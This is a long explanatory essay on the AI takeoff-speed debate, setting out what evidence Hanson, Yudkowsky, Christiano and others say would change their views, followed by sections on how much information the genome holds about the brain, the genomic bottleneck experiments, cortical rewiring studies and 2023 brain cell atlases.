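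In reply, Shah puts the burden of proof on the fast-takeoff view. I think that's right for most technologies, if the historical record shows that jumps are rare. But *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* warns that there are so many comparisons to choose from that people can get whatever answer they like.

### Tomasik's replies to Bostrom

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes several ways AI might jump ahead. Tomasik responded to six of them, but said he was playing devil's advocate and that Bostrom might be right.

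Bostrom's first suggestion was that AI might lack one crucial algorithm. Tomasik found little precedent for an insight that makes such an enormous difference, though he allowed that nuclear weapons might be an exception. Neural networks, for example, developed in stages, from single-layer perceptrons to deep networks. The most important advances in machine learning might halve the error rate, which is commercially valuable but far less than a fast takeoff requires.

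Bostrom had also suggested that people might not notice an AI's progress until it crossed a threshold. Tomasik called this absurd because developers measure performance constantly. That is a good reason to expect developers to notice, but other people might not, since a company can keep its measurements private.

In another of Bostrom's scenarios, an AI that learned to read well enough could suddenly absorb the vast amount of knowledge on the internet. Tomasik answered that humanity as a whole has already read most of the internet, because people wrote it. This is not entirely convincing, because no single person has read more than a tiny part, and one mind that knew all of it might make connections that nobody else could.

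Tomasik's better answer was that reading ability comes in degrees. Before an AI could read like a ten-year-old, another would read like a six-year-old, and its owners would already have let it read the internet. Even earlier, people could have prepared simplified text for a still weaker program. Companies have good reason to do this early, since even a modest improvement can win customers. Tomasik thought the same would be true of general intelligence, because developers could use partial versions of its components and fill the gaps with human workers or special-purpose programs.

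Language models have developed much as he expected. In 2021 Yudkowsky described GPT-3, an early large language model, as memorising shallow patterns from huge datasets, which let it cover many subjects without understanding them deeply. An AI had taken in a great deal of text long before it could read like an educated adult. A new kind of learner might still get much more out of the same text.

Tomasik was also sceptical that self-improvement would start an explosion. He argued that improving something much less intelligent than yourself is usually easier than improving something as intelligent as you are. Human engineers have been doing the easier job, so he thought AI should, if anything, be advancing faster now than when it has to improve itself. He also doubted that a surge of investment once AI reached human level would make much difference. Having 50 times as much hardware would only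 turn one human-level AI into 50, and he expected companies and armies to invest heavily well before then.

Tomasik took the speed of digital minds more seriously. An AI that thought 10,000 times as fast as a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers, and it could copy itself. He expected that slightly weaker AIs would already exist and could help people keep up. Hanson had argued that faster minds would raise economic output once without permanently raising its growth rate, but Tomasik thought even a single increase might change the balance of power between people and machines.

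## What each side has said would change its mind

Hanson has given the most specific answers. In September 2019, two interviewers asked him several times what evidence could change his views (AI Impacts, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*). Christiano named a condition for changing his mind in 2021. Yudkowsky found it harder to name one, but he described some results that would surprise him.

### Large single advances

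Hanson's most direct answer was to ask for examples of big innovations that had greatly improved a system's performance. He was interested in what he calls *lumpiness*, the degree to which progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. Lumpiness affects how much warning people will get. If human-level AI is 200 years away on average but arrives in one unpredictable step, there is a 1-in-200 chance that it arrives next year. If it takes many small steps, the total time might vary by 10% either way, and people who know they are only halfway there can stop worrying that it will arrive next year.

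He also wanted better measurements of AI progress, with each advance weighted by its importance, to show whether advances were getting larger. He recalled a blog post that found AlphaGo was above the trend when plotted against time, but on the trend when plotted against computing power. He agreed AlphaGo was a lump, but thought computing had produced similar lumps for 70 years.

One of Hanson's measures was academic citations. The most cited papers get a fairly small share of all citations, and the pattern is the same in every field. Byrnes replied in November 2019, in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, that this pattern is compatible with sudden advances. The Poincaré conjecture had gone unproven for about a century when Grigori Perelman announced a proof in 2002. He had built on ideas from the 1980s, but nobody knew until his proof whether those ideas were on the right track.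 Yet citations in mathematics follow the usual pattern. Byrnes is right, so the citation figures have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

AI Impacts set a similar condition when it discussed AlphaZero, which learned several board games with one method. It would think a jump near AGI more likely if recent AI progress included at least one substantial discontinuity on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. On other measures, a score could jump merely because somebody had tried to improve it for the first time. AI Impacts added that one good example would matter beyond its effect on the statistics, because it would suggest that the popular expectation of a jump was well founded even if nobody had found a good argument for it.

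A smooth record would be weaker evidence than a jump. Hanson himself pointed out that someone could explain small past advances by saying that researchers had not yet reached the "mother lode". As an invented example, suppose AI's history would contain a large jump in 30% of worlds with a fast takeoff and 5% of worlds with a gradual one. Someone who starts at 20% for fast takeoff should rise to 60% after finding a jump, but fall only to about 16% after finding none.

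### Architecture and the brain

To test how much architecture matters, Hanson suggested building systems with different architectures, varying the amount of work that went into each, and comparing the results. His impression was that good systems owed more to the work of filling in the details than to the architecture diagrams in their papers. A 10% improvement in performance from a better architecture, though useful, would do little to change when powerful AI arrives or how suddenly, whereas a 100-fold improvement could suddenly put one team far ahead of the others.

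At the 2011 debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over two systems built by Lenat, Eurisko and Cyc. Eurisko could modify itself and had an elegant architecture, but its improvement slowed and stopped, which led Lenat to build Cyc. Yudkowsky said that Cyc was meant to take off once it had enough knowledge, and that its failure to do so was "an iota of evidence" against Hanson's view. Hanson said that nobody had known how much knowledge would be enough, so apparently Cyc still had too little. This is a poor defence, because unless he states an amount, no failure of Cyc could count against his view.

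Yudkowsky also said that Hanson's argument requires that there be "no master trick" to learning or producing content. A single method that quickly acquired knowledge in many unrelated fields would therefore count against Hanson.

Hanson also said he would reconsider if researchers had missed a big architectural difference between human and chimpanzee brains, such as an extra structure for abstract thought. He understood the research to show that the two have much the same architecture, and that humans got ahead by accumulating culture. The effect of such a discovery on Yudkowsky's view is less clear, because it would support his belief that architecture matters but weaken his claim that a small change was enough to put humans ahead.

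AI Impacts listed three questions whose answers could make the argument from human evolution compelling:

- Are individual humans radically better than apes at particular mental tasks, and could evolution have been selecting for those tasks?
- Does individual ability explain human success, or does the sharing of ideas across a population explain it?
- How closely does brain size track intelligence or particular skills?

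To count the idea that intelligence rests on one algorithm as evidence for fast takeoff, AI Impacts wanted a strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions, and evidence that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps. If researchers already have the algorithm, the remaining work is mostly adding hardware, which people would ordinarily expect to be gradual.

Hanson would be hard to persuade with neuroscience alone. He noted that a program with 100,000 lines of code may spend 90% of its time on 100 of them. A brain runs all its parts at once, so the equivalent of those 100 lines would take up 90% of its volume. Scientists could therefore explain nearly all of the brain's volume with one simple algorithm and still miss most of what makes the brain work.

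In their 2011 debate, neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky said he would change his mind if scientists agreed that the brain is simple, or if AI improved steadily without new architectures. Both have since taken AI progress of roughly that kind as support for their own views, Hanson because he credits it to content and hardware, and Yudkowsky because the designs were simple.

Christiano proposed a more unusual test in an online exchange with Yudkowsky in November 2021, when they were discussing whether the kind of brain that does science is also good at controlling a body. He thought it was, and predicted that a human brain in an elephant's body would beat an elephant without using tools, probably after some practice. If experts on animals showed that human brains are not especially good at movement, he would think it more likely that general intelligence differs from ordinary machine learning. That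 alone would not convince him of fast takeoff, but he said that enough changes in his view of the nature of AI would.

### Feedback and thresholds

At the 2011 debate, an audience member asked what kind of intelligence explosion would convince Hanson, and suggested self-improving software or tiny robots that build better tiny robots. Hanson said that software already improves itself, though badly, and that steady progress at this would not put one team ahead. To be convinced, he would need to imagine an insight that made one team's AI vastly better at improving itself than everyone else's. A sharp threshold might also convince him, if people had no working robots of this kind and then suddenly had lots of cheap ones.

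Hanson volunteered one case where he could see such a threshold. A *whole-brain emulation* is a computer model of a particular person's scanned brain. The model does nothing useful until it is correct, and then it works as well as the person did and its owner can copy it. If computing were already cheap when the first one worked, the owner could run many at once, but Hanson thought it more likely that computing would still be expensive. The risk also depends on which technology comes last. If scanning came last, he expected a big consortium to pay for the final scan. If modelling brain cells came last, he thought success would be harder to predict and so more disruptive.

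Another questioner asked whether a takeoff would be more likely to stay within one project if AI went quickly from a tenth of human effectiveness to ten times human effectiveness. Both men agreed that it would, with Hanson's qualification that all other speeds stayed the same. That qualification matters because a year is a long time if the world economy is doubling every month. Measuring how fast AI improves itself therefore reveals little about one project's lead without also measuring how fast the project's rivals are improving.

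Yudkowsky came closest to naming a condition just before the questions began. He said the foom scenario "does go out the window" if nobody could build a better architecture than the brain, or run one faster, or produce knowledge faster than civilisation has. He probably did not expect this, since he had just compared a laptop running at two billion cycles a second with a brain running at about 200.

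AI Impacts asked for more specific evidence of an intelligence explosion: a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and lasting feedback loop, and models that predict very fast growth from the relationships between today's variables. Like Hanson, it thought feedback seldom leads to runaway growth. Christiano also expects AI to speed up AI research, starting years before the most dramatic changes, so the existence of feedback doesn't distinguish his view from Yudkowsky's, but how long it takes to build up might.

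The audience voted before the debate and again near the end. Support for Yudkowsky's side fell from 45 to 32 and support for Hanson's fell from 40 to 33, so the debate mainly made people undecided.

### A breakthrough in a neglected field

In 2021 Yudkowsky asked Christiano what would seriously challenge his view before powerful AI was obviously close. Christiano answered that big AI applications would, if they came from clever insights in fields where few people were working. He accepted that his view depends on powerful AI coming out of mainstream research, meaning research with more people and money behind it than language models had in 2021. Small surprises in neglected fields would not trouble him much, but the more valuable the application, the more one example would count against his view.

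Yudkowsky and Christiano had just tested their disagreement on EfficientZero, a new program that had learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. MuZero, an earlier program from the AI company DeepMind, had trained on 200 million frames, and Yudkowsky thought the new result might falsify Christiano's view as applied to current AI. But MuZero had also reached a higher level of play, so the 2,000-fold difference in frames was misleading. The writer Gwern Branwen estimated that a version of MuZero would have needed only about four times as many frames as EfficientZero to play equally well. Christiano guessed that the two previous years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, which would make another fourfold gain unremarkable. Yudkowsky agreed that a fourfold gain over two years was normal for software and did not challenge Christiano's view.

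Three weeks later Christiano claimed some credit, because the gain looked close to the earlier trend, DeepMind had published similar results almost at once, and DeepMind seemed to have cared little about this measure. He said that if only one of these had been true, he would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky conceded "a Bayes point", meaning that the outcome had been more probable on Christiano's view than on his own.

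It is a small point, because Christiano would not have regarded one jump in a minor field as a refutation. Yudkowsky also complained, reasonably, that Christiano's view offers little reassurance if it permits jumps wherever few people are working, since powerful AI could come from such a place. The best test is therefore whether small groups with a new idea overtake large, well-funded ones at something valuable.

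### Results that would surprise Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky told Christiano that he found it hard to name a future event that would test his own view, because he thinks most of the future is unpredictable. When the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him whether he had made any predictions between 2008 and 2015 about what AI would be able to do before AGI, Yudkowsky said nothing particular came to mind.

Yudkowsky had still changed his mind about some things. In a late 2021 discussion with Ngo, he counted GPT-3 as some evidence for a view close to Christiano's, because Dario Amodei, OpenAI's former research head, held that view and had predicted something like GPT-3 in advance. Yudkowsky had also come to think that the range of human ability was a little wider than he used to believe, since Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating the world's best players.

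He described three results that he would find surprising or strange:

- AI produces correct science papers by having a huge number of shallow thoughts.
- Advanced mathematics turns out to be harder for AI than inventing nanotechnology.
- AIs that can hold humanlike conversations and run their own companies remain poor at science for a long time.

The science papers would be hard to use as a test. If an AI began to write them, Yudkowsky would suspect that its training had given it deep thought after all, so someone would also have to show how it had reached its results. Good reviews would not settle the matter either, because he doesn't trust the review system. Ngo remarked that this made it harder to find tests on which they disagreed. The third result is easier to check, since it mostly requires comparing dates.

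Ngo's opinion moved in both directions. He once found the rise of humans a fairly compelling precedent for a sudden takeoff, but changed his mind after learning how much of it might be due to culture, which he thought would be absent from AI training. Thinking through the steps needed to invent nanotechnology made him more sympathetic to a sharp jump.

Byrnes named no finding that would change his mind in his 2019 reply to Hanson. He called a transition lasting weeks or months reasonably likely, but he had not set out his reasons and was not very confident in them. He came closer to naming such a finding in 2025, when he challenged gradualists to name a bottleneck, since a convincing answer would undermine his forecast.

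### The tests compared

The last column of the table is an inference from each side's arguments, and its holders have not necessarily agreed to it.

| Finding | View it would favour | Who says so | Does the other view predict it too? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One innovation transformed an AI system's performance | Fast takeoff | Hanson | Only as a rare event |
| AI recently jumped on a measure people were already trying to improve | Fast takeoff | AI Impacts | Only as a rare event |
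| A better architecture improves performance 100-fold for the same effort | Fast takeoff | Hanson | Not in one step, though many small steps could add up to it |
| Human brains differ greatly in architecture from those of other primates | Fast takeoff | Hanson | Christiano's version allows it; Hanson's does not |
| Intelligence is unusually simple | Fast takeoff | Yudkowsky; AI Impacts, if simple inventions also tend to cause jumps | Christiano's version allows it; Hanson's does not |
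| Human brains are not especially good at controlling bodies | Fast takeoff, weakly | Christiano | Christiano predicts the opposite |
| A clever insight in an uncrowded field produces a big AI application | Fast takeoff | Christiano | No, and less so the more valuable the application |
| AI research has a very fast and lasting feedback loop | Fast takeoff | AI Impacts | Partly; Christiano expects feedback that builds up over years |
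| AI goes very quickly from a tenth of human effectiveness to ten times | Fast takeoff within one project | Hanson and Yudkowsky | Yes, if the rest of the world speeds up as well |
| AI improves steadily without much new architecture | Gradual progress | Hanson | Yes, until someone finds the missing insight |
| AIs that converse and run companies stay poor at science for years | Gradual progress | Yudkowsky, who would find it strange | Byrnes's version allows it; Yudkowsky's does not |

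## How much information specifies a human brain

One disputed question is whether intelligence is unusually simple, and the human genome offers a way to measure this. Everything inborn about a brain has to develop from a fertilised egg, so the length of the egg's DNA seems to limit how complicated the inborn design can be. Yudkowsky used this argument in 2011, according to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*. He said that the genome holds 750 megabytes, nearly all of it junk, and that the brain is not very complicated compared with Windows Vista. He put the number of genes for the whole body at 30,000. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) puts the number of protein-coding genes at roughly 20,000.

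### From base pairs to megabytes

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each can take one of four forms, so it carries at most 2 bits of information. The whole genome therefore carries at most about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A person inherits two copies of the genome, but they are so alike that the second adds little.

Most of this DNA probably has no function. Genome length is a poor guide to complexity, since one lungfish's genome is more than 40 times as long as ours. To estimate the functional share, biologists look for DNA that natural selection has preserved. If a stretch of DNA matters, changes to it tend to harm the animals that carry them, so it changes less over millions of years than DNA that does nothing.

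Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, looked for long stretches in which pairs of mammal species showed no insertions or deletions. They treated the excess over the number expected by chance as functional and extrapolated to the present, which gave a 95% range of 7.1% to 9.2% of the genome. *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023) reports that a later comparison of 240 mammals gave at least 11.6%. Sullivan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease*, counted more strictly, including only individual bases with strong signs of protection. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) gives a range of 3% to 15% for studies of this general kind.

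The much higher figure of 80% comes from ENCODE, a project that mapped biochemical activity across the genome and counted any active DNA as functional.

| Measure | Share of genome | Information at 2 bits per base |
|---|---|---|
| Whole genome | 100% | 775 MB |
| Biochemically active (ENCODE) | about 80% | 620 MB |
| Highest estimate from selection | 15% | 116 MB |
| Comparison of 240 mammals | at least 11.6% | 83 MB |
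| Rands and colleagues | 8.2% | 63 MB |
| Strongly protected single bases | 3.5% | 25 MB |

The estimates based on selection suit this argument better, because ENCODE's figure includes DNA that could change without affecting the animal. Some DNA may also matter only as a spacer. A commenter on the debate transcript pointed out that a spacer adds almost nothing to the description if any random sequence of the same length would work.

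Attempts to derive a limit from theory have been less successful. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a 2007 post, Yudkowsky calculated that selection could maintain at most 25 megabytes of meaningful DNA against mutation. Simulations did not support this limit, and one version suggested that the entire genome could be meaningful. Galeota-Sprung and colleagues also found that the burden of harmful mutations probably doesn't limit the functional share of the genome much.

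Only part of the functional DNA concerns the brain. Yudkowsky later guessed that a tenth of it holds the brain's wiring algorithms, which would be about 7.5 megabytes. Many genes work both in the brain and elsewhere, so the functional DNA can't be divided cleanly. But even the whole functional genome is probably little more than 100 megabytes.

### The genomic bottleneck

A list of the brain's connections would be far longer. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, assumed 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 synapses, or connections, each. To name the target of one connection among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. The full list is therefore

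10¹⁴ connections × 37 bits = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

or about 460 terabytes, before recording how strong any connection is. This is about 600,000 times the capacity of the whole genome, and about 7 million times the 63 megabytes that Rands and colleagues' estimate implies. Zador calls the mismatch the "genomic bottleneck".

A genome can be large enough to list every connection in a very small brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table showing which of them connect to which needs only about 90,000 bits. Its genome could hold that table more than 2,000 times. The human genome is about 30 times as long as the worm's, but the human brain has several hundred million times as many neurons as the worm.

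Zador concluded that a mammal's genome must hold rules for wiring the brain. A rule can be much shorter than a list of the connections it produces. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" specifies a grid of any size.

Zador argued that most animal behaviour is innate, since a colt can walk within hours of birth and spiders can hunt as soon as they are born. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. He thought evolution did most of the learning and stored the results in the genome, so he did not conclude that the genome's rules describe one general-purpose learner. This is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's belief that the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm that starts out random. But Zador also thought the cortex might consist of many copies of one basic circuit, since the areas for sight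 and hearing have similar wiring. A small genome therefore implies compact rules, but those rules could include a great deal of knowledge specific to a species.

### An experiment with artificial networks

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, tested whether compact rules can produce a neural network that works before it has any experience (*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, 2024). A large network represented the brain, and a much smaller one represented the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a binary label. The small network took the labels of two neurons and calculated the strength, or weight, of the connection between them. The researchers could generate the whole large network by running the small one on every pair.

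They trained the large network on a task for a short time, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. The small network's imperfect copy became the large network's new starting point, and the cycle repeated. They ran 500 cycles for recognising handwritten digits. They then tested the large network using only the generated weights, with no further training.

| Task | Compression | Accuracy with generated weights | Accuracy after ordinary training |
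|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Small colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score about 10% on either task. In the first row, 1,973 numbers in the small network replaced 636,010 in the large one. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights, accuracy fell to chance, so the small network had encoded which connections go where. On the video game BeamRider, a network compressed about 3,500-fold played almost as well as a trained one. For a simulated running animal, the main result used only 4.9-fold compression, and performance declined modestly beyond that.

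The experiment supports Zador's claim that a short set of rules can specify a working network. It doesn't show that such rules could specify a brain, which would need compression hundreds of times greater than the experiment's best result. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that the smallest possible rule-generating network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so larger networks might allow far more compression. But that is a minimum, and a hard task may need a much larger rule-generating network. Artificial networks also contain a lot of redundancy, since engineers can often delete 90% of their weights with little loss of accuracy.

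Learning matters more than innate skill in the takeoff dispute, and compact rules only sometimes store features that help a network learn a new task. The compressed photograph networks started with higher scores but improved no faster than ordinary ones. A network generated from rules for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights. Generated weights did help in other tests. When the researchers generated only the first layer from rules learned on photographs, the network reached 50% accuracy on house numbers in about 3.2 passes through the data, against 4.8 when they copied that layer directly. When they made gravity 50% stronger for the simulated running animal, a network that started from generated weights adapted much faster than a direct copy of a trained one.

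A follow-up, *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026), applied the method to a network that gained modules as it learned more tasks. Connections that the network learned directly were hard to compress in the newest modules, but connections generated by the method were about equally compressible in old and new modules. In this network, at least, one compact set of rules could produce many modules.

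### What the genome does not contain

Computer scientists often measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. That length depends on the programming language, and a genome is written for a living cell. A commenter on the debate transcript objected that human DNA placed in water would not produce a brain. The cell supplies an enormous amount of machinery that the DNA needs.

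This is a fair objection to treating 775 megabytes as a complete description. But yeast has much of the same basic machinery and no brain, so most of that machinery is unlikely to be specific to brain design. The missing cell is a bigger problem for someone trying to write an equivalent program. A gene only has to specify a protein, which chemistry then folds into shape, while a programmer would have to write code for whichever effects of that protein matter to learning. But the programmer could leave out everything that merely keeps cells alive, so the program might be longer or shorter than the brain's share of the genome.

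The environment also contributes. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, Chris Hallquist's reply to the 2011 debate, argues that a simple genome does not imply a simple brain, because a developing brain takes in information from outside. This is true of an adult brain, which Yudkowsky agrees contains vastly more information than the genome. But a newborn has received little of that information and can already learn. As commenters pointed out in reply, the genome therefore still puts an upper limit on how complicated a learner has to be, provided the learner also gets a childhood's worth of experience.

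### How much fits in a few megabytes

Even if the brain's inborn design takes up only 7.5 megabytes, it need not be simple. That space could hold ten principles of 750 kilobytes each, or 7,500 mechanisms of one kilobyte each. Natural selection also preserves much smaller pieces. Ponting describes more than 400,000 protected stretches of non-coding DNA whose purpose nobody has explained. Their median length is 20 bases, or 5 bytes. If they were all that long, together they would take up about 2 megabytes. Many of them probably have nothing to do with the brain, and several may belong to one mechanism, but they show how many distinct parts a short genome can hold.

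The genome is large enough to specify either Yudkowsky's ten missing insights or Hanson's hundreds of specific kinds of learning, so its size gives a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two views. It is evidence against a design with billions of separately specified parts, but neither man proposed one. To choose between ten parts and thousands, researchers have to look at the brain itself, for instance by counting its regions and cell types.

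The comparison with Windows Vista is also weaker than it sounds. Hallquist imagined that programmers who had to squeeze Windows into much less space might reuse code in ways that suited only that program, and learn little about how to build a more powerful one. Some commenters disagreed, arguing that insight means doing a lot with little code. One mentioned a project that aimed to provide the main functions of an operating system and its office programs in about 20,000 lines. Either view could be right, and the length of the finished code does not show whether the programmers gained any insight.

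### Short designs can be hard to find

A short design can take a very long time to discover. There are about 10³⁰ different strings of 100 bits, the amount of information in 50 base pairs. A computer that tested a billion billion strings every second would need about 40,000 years to try them all. Researchers and evolution do not search blindly, but the example shows that a design's length does not limit how much work it can take to find. A commenter on the debate transcript thought that one megabyte containing 1,000 deep insights would be much harder to understand than a vastly longer description containing ten insights and many lists of parts.

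One of Zador's examples is a very short rule that takes an enormous search to carry out: given the rules of Go, find the network that plays it as well as possible. Tomasik makes a similar point with AIXI(tl), a theoretically optimal design for general intelligence that would take an astronomical amount of computation to run. Evolution's search involved quadrillions of animals over hundreds of millions of years. Human engineers may need far less search, since evolution is slow and inefficient, but we can't infer how much less from the few megabytes it produced. Even in Shuvaev and colleagues' experiment, the researchers obtained the compact rules only by repeatedly training the large network.

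Large language models also develop from short descriptions. nanoGPT, an open codebase by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, defines a language model in about 300 lines and trains it with about 300 more. At 40 characters a line, that is roughly 24 kilobytes, about 1/300 of Yudkowsky's 7.5 megabytes. According to its documentation, the code can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, in about four days on eight high-end chips. The trained model's 124 million weights take up about 500 megabytes at four bytes each, roughly 20,000 times the size of the code.

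The comparison supports the idea that a complicated mind could grow from a small program, but GPT-2 is far below human ability, and a short program for a weak system does not show that the program for a strong one would be equally short. The 600 lines also rely on a large software library, much as DNA relies on the cell. They omit decades of earlier research on neural networks and the training data, which is about nine billion words and pieces of words, mostly written by people using brains that evolution had already produced.

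## How many different parts a brain has

The size of the genome does not show how many principles the brain uses, and neuroscientists have not agreed on an answer. The cortex looks much the same almost everywhere, while smaller structures deep in the brain contain thousands of cell types. Neuroscientists still dispute whether the cortex also works in much the same way everywhere.

### One circuit repeated across the cortex

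The best-known argument that the whole cortex works in basically the same way comes from the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In the 1950s he lowered electrodes into the cortex of cats and found that neurons lying one above another tended to respond to the same kind of touch on the same patch of skin. He called such a stack a column. In a 1978 essay, he proposed that the whole cortex consists of columns that all process their input in basically the same way. Visual cortex would then deal with vision because the eyes send signals to it, and it would need no special machinery for seeing.

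If Mountcastle was right, researchers who worked out what one column does would understand most of the cortex. Many of the modules Hanson counts would then be learned content. Byrnes holds a similar view, believing that the cortex is more or less one learning algorithm.

The most famous experimental support comes from ferrets, which are born with brains so immature that surgeons can still redirect the nerve fibres growing from their eyes. Surgeons removed some of the tissue that these fibres normally grow into, and cut off the auditory thalamus, which relays sound to the cortex, from its usual input. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus, which passed visual signals on to the auditory cortex (Roe, Pallas and colleagues, 1992, *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*).

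Neurons in this rewired auditory cortex responded more weakly than those in normal visual cortex, and to larger areas of the visual field. But about the same proportion preferred lines at a particular angle or movement in a particular direction. The same laboratory reported in *A map of visual space induced in primary auditory cortex* that the rewired cortex had also formed a map of the retina. Auditory cortex normally maps sound along one dimension, from low notes to high. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur found in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* that cells preferring the same angle were grouped together, as they are in visual cortex, though less neatly.

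Some of the wiring changed too. Pallas, Littman and Moore (1999), in *Cross-modal reorganization of callosal connectivity without altering thalamocortical projections*, found that the connections between the auditory cortices on the two sides of the brain had changed, while those from the thalamus to the cortex had not.

In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway*, von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) rewired only one side of the ferrets' brains to find out what the animals experienced. They trained the ferrets to go one way for a sound and the other way for a light, showing the lights only to the normal side. When they then showed a light to the rewired side, the ferrets went the way they had been trained to go for a light. If the ferrets had experienced it as a sound, they should have gone the other way, as Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen,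 thunder always heard* (2006) explains. They could also tell striped patterns apart with the rewired pathway, but only if the stripes were coarser than a normal ferret needs. Auditory cortex can therefore learn to support vision, though not as well as visual cortex does.

Human brains can do something similar without surgery. Brain scans in the 1990s showed that people who had been blind from an early age used their visual cortex to read Braille. When Leonardo Cohen and his colleagues briefly disrupted it with magnetic pulses, the blind readers made more mistakes, but the pulses did not affect sighted people's sense of touch. One woman, blind from birth, could no longer read Braille after strokes damaged her visual cortex on both sides, although she could still feel the dots. Later scans of people born blind showed that parts of their visual cortex respond more strongly to sentences than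 to lists of unconnected words, which counts against the view that language depends on circuits found only in language areas.

The neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer disputed this reading in a 2023 review that covered both the ferrets and blind people. They argued that an area that seems to take on a new job could often do some of it already, and that losing its usual input merely strengthens that ability. If they are right, these cases show that areas of the cortex overlap in what they can do, which is a weaker claim than saying any area could do anything.

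### The case against a single computation

In *The atoms of neural computation*, Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) wrote that after nearly four decades there was still no consensus on whether the cortex repeats a "canonical" circuit throughout. They suggested that the cortex contains varied building blocks, each carrying out a different elementary operation, and that its areas differ in which blocks they have and how they combine them.

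*Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation*, which sets out the paper's evidence, objects to the ferret experiments mainly because seeing and hearing are both forms of pattern recognition, so the visual and auditory areas might share a design that the rest of the cortex lacks. The surgery also relied on chemical signals that guide growing nerve fibres, and the two areas share some of these signals. Its authors knew of no published success in sending visual input to a very different area, such as the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and short-term memory. That experiment would be a better test, but the absence of a result is only weak evidence, because the surgery might fail for reasons unrelated to what the prefrontal cortex could learn.

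The stronger evidence that areas of the cortex differ is physical. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex have up to 23 times as many spines, the tiny bumps where they receive signals, as neurons in the primary visual areas. In motor cortex, local connections run mainly from the upper layers to the lower ones, whereas many in sensory areas run upwards. Most excitatory connections in the cortex weaken when a neuron fires repeatedly, but some in the frontal cortex briefly strengthen, which may help keep information active after a stimulus has gone. The mixture of inhibitory neurons also varies from area to area.

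To explain why the cortex nevertheless looks so uniform, Marcus and his co-authors hypothesised that cells grow to standard shapes in standard layers, and that chemical tags then determine which neighbours each cell connects to. Two areas that look alike under a microscope could therefore contain different circuits. The researchers did not claim to know which computations the different areas perform.

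Byrnes accepts that areas differ, but he thinks they differ mainly in their settings and in which areas they connect to. Two AI networks can differ in a similar way when developers give them the same training method but different sizes and learning speeds. Having 23 times as many spines could be such a difference, since it affects how many signals a neuron receives but not necessarily what the neuron does with them. The connections that strengthen with use are harder to explain this way, because they might let a circuit do something that other circuits can't. Part of the disagreement is about how large a difference has to be before it counts as a second algorithm.

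### What the cell atlases found

In 2023, researchers published the first cell atlases to cover nearly every region of the human and mouse brain. They measured which genes were active in each of several million cells and used software to group cells with similar gene activity. A cell's active genes affect its shape, electrical behaviour and the chemicals it uses to signal, so the number of groups is a reasonable guide to the number of cell types.

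Siletti, Hodge and colleagues (2023), in *Transcriptomic diversity of cell types across the adult human brain*, sampled more than three million cell nuclei from about 100 places in the brains of three donors. They sorted the nuclei into 31 broad groups, then 461 clusters, and finally 3,313 subclusters, though they considered the subclusters less reliable. Nordic Life Science's *Cell atlases of the human brain presented in Science* reports that about 80% of the cell types are neurons. The rest are cells that support or protect neurons.

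The variety is mostly outside the cortex. One of the 31 groups, named "splatter" neurons because they were scattered across the plot, comes mainly from the hypothalamus, midbrain and hindbrain. It made up less than 9% of the sampled cells but accounted for 1,145 of the 3,313 subclusters, or 35%. One small relay centre in the hindbrain, which handles signals about taste, breathing and temperature, contained 147 subclusters. The cerebellum, which holds most of the brain's neurons, was the least varied region. Siletti told Axios, in *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023), that the team was "a bit surprised" and that the result probably reflects how complex the brainstem's circuits are.

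The mouse brain has a similar pattern. In *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) found 5,322 cell types among about four million cells, 5,205 of them neuronal. The table gives their main groups of neurons. Some types belong to both the second and third groups.

| Group of mouse neurons | Types |
|---|---|
| Excitatory neurons of the cortex, hippocampus and smell areas | 517 |
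| Inhibitory neurons of those areas and of structures just beneath the cortex | 1,051 |
| Hypothalamus and neighbouring parts of the amygdala | 1,404 |
| Excitatory neurons of the thalamus and its neighbour, the epithalamus | 148 |
| Excitatory, serotonin and dopamine neurons of the midbrain and hindbrain | 1,431 |
| Inhibitory neurons of the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum | 1,040 |

The last two groups make up nearly half of all neuron types. The cortex and closely related structures have a middling number of types, although together they take up 4 to 15 times as much space as any other major structure. In *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues (2023) made a separate atlas by a different method and also found the greatest variety in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus.

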